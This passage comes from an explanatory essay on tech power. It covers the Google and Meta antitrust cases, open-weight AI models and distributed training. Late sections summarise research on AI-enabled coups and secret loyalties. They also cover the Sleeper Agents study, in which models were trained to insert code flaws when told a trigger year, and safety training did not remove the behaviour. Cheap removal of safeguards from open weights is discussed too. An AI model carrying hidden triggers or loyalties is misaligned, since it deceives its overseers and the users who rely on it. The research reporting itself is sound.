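Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025. Google appealed in January 2026 and the governments in February, according to the timeline in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. Google argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The US Department of Justice replies that even a company with the best product may not use exclusionary contracts to weaken its rivals. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December 2026. The court had not set a hearing date by 21 October, when the governments filed their brief.

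The limits on contracts have applied since 3 February 2026. Data sharing takes longer because a five-member technical committee has to help set privacy and security standards and vet the companies that want the data. Its first three members began full work only on 30 March. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) estimated that rivals would get access in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest, more than two years after the ruling that Google had broken the law. In August the parties were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff, according to a later Department of Justice filing (2026).

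Google asked to pause the sharing during its appeal. Mehta refused in May because the sharing was still months away, but said Google could ask again once a competitor was ready. In June he limited Google's access to the information that would-be competitors give the committee.

Independent supervision may still be one of the order's strengths. Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* points out that the committee and the governments lead the process, whereas the Digital Markets Act gives Google considerable discretion over how it first complies. The EU has since become more specific. In July 2026, it ordered Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies (ABC News, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026).

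### Meta, TikTok and MySpace

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020. It claimed that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and asked a court to undo both purchases. To prove a monopoly, the FTC had to define the market. It chose "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. In its view, this market included Snapchat and a small network called MeWe but not TikTok or YouTube.

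Judge James Boasberg rejected this definition on 18 November 2025. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts by friends. They spent much of the rest watching videos from strangers, as they would on TikTok. Boasberg also found evidence in outages, as many people turned to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps failed in October 2021, and to Meta's apps when TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025. He concluded that these services competed and that Meta did not have a monopoly. The FTC had to show that Meta had monopoly power now, so Meta's position a decade earlier was not enough.

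The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive its antitrust case against Meta (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Meta replies that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports Meta and objects to the FTC's account of social media competition (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

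TikTok's rise is good evidence for the view that markets can limit platform power. It became available outside China in 2017 and had a billion monthly users by 2021, although Facebook and Instagram already had enormous networks. MySpace's decline is an older example. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005, and the next year MySpace was briefly the most visited website in the United States. Facebook had overtaken it in the US by 2009, and News Corporation sold it in 2011 for a reported $35 million.

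Both newcomers got around the network effect. Facebook started at one university and then opened at others, so a student needed only their classmates to be on it. In the earlier example of services A and B, if each user cared about only 15 people, A's network would be worth 15, less than the 20 for B's better quality, so everyone would gain by moving to B, even alone. TikTok users didn't need friends on the service, because it recommended videos by strangers.

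This explanation also implies that displacement is less likely for services that depend on private contacts, such as WhatsApp, which TikTok has not replaced. Someone who leaves Facebook for TikTok will find plenty to watch but may lose touch with relatives. Boasberg's evidence shows that the companies compete for people's time, but not that TikTok can replace every use of Facebook.

Google is a harder case for the market argument, because its share of search grew for more than a decade. Neeva, a start-up with an AI-based search engine, left the market for lack of distribution. Mehta found that tens of millions of people were using AI chatbots to get information they had previously looked for with search engines, but chatbots were not yet close to replacing those engines. An OpenAI witness estimated that slightly more than half of what people wanted from ChatGPT depended on uncommon queries,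 for which Google has the best data. Chatbots may well displace traditional search, though some will need an established company's search index to do it.

### One platform after another

Even when a dominant service falls, control may remain just as concentrated. If a newcomer takes over a company's 90% market share, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, is above 8,000 both before and after. People also lose what they cannot take with them. In 2019 MySpace admitted losing much of the music its users had uploaded before 2016, reportedly more than 50 million songs. The replacement may be no more accountable. In January 2026, after Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or face a ban, a joint venture whose investors include Oracle took over the American business, and users had no vote on who would control it.

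Supporters of the market argument can reasonably argue that the threat of replacement makes dominant companies behave better. Meta, for example, spent heavily on short videos in response to TikTok. But this pressure rewards whatever holds people's attention, and may do little to protect privacy or help users leave. A dominant company can also buy a promising rival before it becomes a threat, as the FTC accused Meta of doing with Instagram.

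### Delay, capture and the cost of complying

The FTC reviewed the Instagram purchase in 2012 and allowed it. When Boasberg ruled 13 years later, Facebook, Instagram and their competitors had changed too much for the FTC's theory to apply. The AT&T case took more than nine years from the first complaint to the break-up, but telephone service changed slowly enough for the remedy to remain useful.

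American enforcers have so far failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up major technology companies, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. In the third case, over Google's advertising technology business, a Virginia judge ordered rules on how Google may treat rivals but did not make it sell anything, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Such rules avoid the disruption of a break-up, but someone has to keep checking that the company follows them. KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* argues that the remedies in the Google search case will need deep technical expertise and continuous monitoring.

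Regulators sometimes protect the companies they oversee, a problem called capture. In 1955 the FCC supported AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing, because it accepted that the device could harm telephone service. An appeals court overruled the FCC the next year. The FCC later opened the network to other companies' devices with its Carterfone decision, so capture need not be permanent, but it can delay competition for years.

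Antitrust cases can also lose political support. The Justice Department had wanted AT&T to sell its manufacturing company, but in 1956 it agreed to a settlement that left AT&T whole. In 1981 the defence secretary urged the department to drop its later case, but the official in charge refused. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order, and a new administration stopped seeking a break-up in 2001. By contrast, the Google search case has continued with support from both Republican and Democratic administrations.

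Regulation can also help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, around the time the GDPR took effect in 2018. Websites soon cut their use of these companies by about 15%. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among the companies rose by 17%. The number of outside companies that websites used had recovered by the end of the year.

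Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small firms or by placing the main duties on gatekeepers, as the Digital Markets Act does. But rules that help small companies may still require work from them. Before a competitor can receive Google's search data, it must meet security standards, agree to regular audits and present a plan for competing in search.

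## Open-weight AI models and training across many owners

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model without asking permission, whereas a company that wants Google's search data has to pass a security review. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy can adapt the model and run it on their own machines, and its developer cannot switch it off. Copying the weights costs very little, but producing them, or running the model for millions of people, takes chips, data centres and money that far fewer organisations have.

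### Where control sits

| Layer | Who controls it | What an open-weight release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones | Nothing |
| Data centres | Mainly large cloud and AI companies | Users can choose where to run the model |
| Training | Developers with enough chips, data and specialists | Others can adapt the model but can rarely rebuild it |
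| Weights | The developer, if it keeps them private | Anyone can keep and copy them |
| Service | Companies whose apps people already use | Any company can offer the same model |

No single site holds a large share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the largest sites held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. But one company can own many sites, as in ordinary cloud hosting.

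Running the strongest open models also takes expensive hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so storing them at one byte each takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory. This requires a server with about eight top-end chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Many users therefore pay a hosting company to run open models for them. They can switch fairly easily because other hosts can offer the same weights.

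Open weights do little to limit the power of companies that control the apps through which people reach AI. Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp regardless of whether their weights were open.

A model can have open weights without being open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. Without the data, outsiders can change how a model behaves, but they cannot rebuild it or fully check what went into it.

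### Does "open" AI still depend on a few firms?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature, argue that people wrongly apply their expectations of open-source software to AI. A programmer with a laptop can take free software, improve it and compete with its maker. To do the same with a large AI model, someone also needs computing power, data, and people to label the data and correct the model's answers. Releasing even a fully documented model therefore leaves most of the industry's concentration in place.

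They add that openness can benefit the largest companies. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that many AI developers use, so outsiders' work often fits easily into Meta's own systems. Cloud companies earn money by renting out chips, no matter whose model runs on them. Companies have also used the word "open" when lobbying for exemptions from rules.

Their argument has held up well for chips and data centres. Marin, a project whose developers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in 2026. Few people could have paid for the computing power. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), it was a gift from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang.

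The argument is weaker for the models themselves, because several newer companies now make strong ones. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, counts four substantial providers of closed models and far more providers of open ones, but calls adoption of open models "brutally concentrated".

### How far open models trail

In 2023 and 2024 the best-known open-weight models came mainly from Meta and the French company Mistral. Chinese companies have since taken the lead. Lambert's timeline of key releases lists four from February to August 2026, all from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes GLM, or Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are also widely used.

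*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its test score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap widens daily until a better open model appears. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to their best internal systems is probably larger.

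The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that open models were an average of four months behind from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public questions, or those questions may have ended up in the training data.

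The best open developers seem to use much less computing power than the largest closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released six months earlier, is 5 × 10²⁶. The two models scored about the same on Epoch's index, so Moonshot caught up using roughly 1/86 of the computing power.

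Better methods probably explain much of that saving, but some of it may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting with the House Select Committee on China, cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. If distillation accounts for much of these developers' progress, open models depend on closed ones to keep improving.

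Developers can also stop releasing weights. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, though by October Lambert listed the Muse family among open-weight models. Unlike Twitter, which could cut off outside apps overnight, these companies cannot take back weights people have already downloaded. But a business that wants to keep its models current still has to wait for the next release.

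### What the House chairmen found

The two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026. They warn that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese models and compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what three companies told the lawmakers. Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent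 developer recognised the Moonshot model.

These details partly weaken the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, and running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The companies seem to have credible exit for most of these uses.

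The chairmen's claims about the future are better supported. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing would look much like this. A model may also contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and a company cannot look for that behaviour without knowing which model its supplier used.

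*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports some of a set of 12 recommendations. One is that the US government support American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", which would show buyers which models a product contains.

### Training over slow connections

Many owners could in principle pool their chips and train a model together, which would spread control over training as well as over the finished weights. The main obstacle is communication between machines. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, uses its share of the data to calculate how the parameters should change, and exchanges the results with the others after every step. Data centres use very fast internal connections for this.

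In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which needs far fewer exchanges:

1. Everyone starts with the same copy of the model and different training data.
2. Each participant trains their copy for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
3. They subtract their new parameters from the starting ones, to record how far their own training moved the model.
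4. They exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update the starting copy, and everyone begins the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after a round of training two participants have it at 0.90 and 0.80. It has fallen by an average of 0.15, so in the simplest version both participants start the next round at 0.85. DiLoCo also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates.

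For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange is 20 GB. Over 500 steps of ordinary training, a participant would send 10,000 GB. With DiLoCo, they send one set of parameter differences after the 500 steps. If they also round each number to one byte, that set is 10 GB, a thousandth as much data. On a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, the upload takes about 22 minutes instead of 15 days.

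Less frequent exchanges reduce the model's quality because the copies drift apart in between. The original experiments lost little quality with an exchange every 500 steps, but *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a much larger loss in a test with eight chips on connections of 100 megabits a second. Lengthening the interval from 100 to 500 steps raised the share of time the chips were busy from 36% to 74%, but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.65 to 22.67. At 1,000 steps, perplexity was 28.17.

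More participants also make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

DiLoCo does not necessarily spread ownership. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. Douillard, Rush and colleagues developed a later version at Google, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with 236 times less bandwidth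 than ordinary training, and matched the quality of training in one place. In Buterin's terms, a company that trains this way in its own data centres has decentralised the architecture but kept political control centralised.

### The largest runs by scattered owners

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model that separate owners had trained together over the internet by March 2026. The table compares it with two earlier attempts and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The compute figures use the standard estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

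| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training data | Approximate compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 on the seven tests Lidin and colleagues used, despite being trained on about half as much data. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and both open and closed models had improved greatly since then.

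The earlier projects admitted only approved participants, while Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware join. Its organisers therefore had to guard against people who sent useless work or copied somebody else's. A program called a validator tested a sample of the contributions by measuring whether each one improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether the improvement was larger on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, as it should be if they had trained on their assigned data. Participants who failed this check received a negative score. The system paid contributors in cryptocurrency tokens.

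In practice, few people could take part, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost far more than most people could afford. Participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and the validator decided whose work to include. Cloudflare did not control the model, but the run depended on it, as many websites do.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest closed models. Covenant-72B likewise used about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, a closed model, but about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight one. These projects are therefore much closer in scale to the leading open-weight companies than to the largest closed training runs.

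Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that its organisers can find enough chips. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, 40 times the total for Covenant-72B but well short of the total for Grok 4. Bitcoin's miners have built about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations. Miners earn money from their equipment every day, however, and a training project would have to offer owners something similar.

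### The fear that a few will control the strongest AI

Besides prices and privacy, people who want to spread AI capability worry about concentrated power. Vitalik Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that putting the strongest AI under one company, government or world body could create a power that nobody else could check. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin reasons that people turn to a powerful protector when attack is easy, so making defence easier can help small groups stay independent.

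*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but troops did not storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed one person, people could no longer stop a coup by refusing orders. If only one company or government had the best AI, it could also use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than its opponents.

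The third danger Davidson and colleagues describe is secret loyalty, where someone involved in training makes a model serve them without others noticing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested a simpler kind of hidden behaviour by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 but insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This supports the claim that secret loyalties could be hard to remove, though nobody has yet used AI to carry out the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe.

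Open weights protect against some of this. No company can withdraw a downloaded model from a newspaper, an opposition party or a court, and independent researchers can study it. Mozilla gives more everyday examples, such as an app that East African farmers can use without a phone signal to diagnose disease in cassava plants.

But open weights do not give everyone equal power. An organisation with 1,000 times as many chips can run about 1,000 times as many copies of the same model. The strongest closed models also stay several months ahead, and that lead could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up research. If the leader's progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old speed. Governments that already repress their people can download the weights too. The House chairmen found records of a Chinese military project that was to use four Chinese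 companies' models on an isolated network, according to IANS.

### The fear that dangerous AI will spread

Opponents of releasing the weights of the strongest models point out that a release can't be undone. A company that runs a closed model can block a criminal's account or add a safeguard after discovering a new kind of misuse. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't do either to those copies. The chairmen say that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing power.

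The clearest evidence concerns hacking. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The House report adds a real case from South Korea, where intruders breached several large banks in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attack might have succeeded without the model, since skilled hackers broke into banks long before they had AI.

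Open models have improved quickly at cyberattack tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a set of tests that included building complete attacks from known flaws (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By December, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither could complete the hardest network (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

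The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. They rely partly on a report by an American AI developer with a commercial interest in the matter. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found in October that GLM-5.3 still lagged by about six months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months in July and thinks the gap has broadly held. The lag seems real, but it gives defenders only a few months to prepare for each new level of hacking ability.

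Releasing weights also makes regulation harder. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and so needs extra safety work, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but a threshold based on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. Training over the internet could weaken oversight further, because thousands of small sites are much harder for inspectors to find than one large data centre. For now, the small scale of these projects limits the problem.

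### Proposals between the two

Many proposals try to spread the benefits of AI without releasing every set of weights. For example, a developer could first give a new model to people who defend important software, then publish the weights once they have repaired the flaws it found. Open developers already lag behind closed ones, which has a similar effect, but a deliberate delay would need both Chinese and American companies to agree.

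Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out texts that could help someone make biological weapons. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to retrain them with up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because finding software flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit them.

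Davidson and colleagues want several independent institutions to have access to the strongest AI, so that no president or chief executive has sole access. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could use the models without holding the weights. Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, and developers would publish rules that forbid their models from helping anyone to seize power. This arrangement keeps dangerous abilities away from most criminals, but it relies on developers to honour it and on auditors to find behaviour that a skilled insider has hidden.

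Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not have stopped Chinese developers from publishing open weights or removed the copies people already had.

In a January 2025 essay, Buterin added to d/acc a plan for slowing AI in an emergency. He would begin by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that was not enough, large AI chips would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. By withholding the signatures, the bodies could cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each signature would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country's machines and leave another's running. The plan would slow dangerous AI without handing it to a single owner, but it would also give three institutions the power to shut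 down most of the world's AI.
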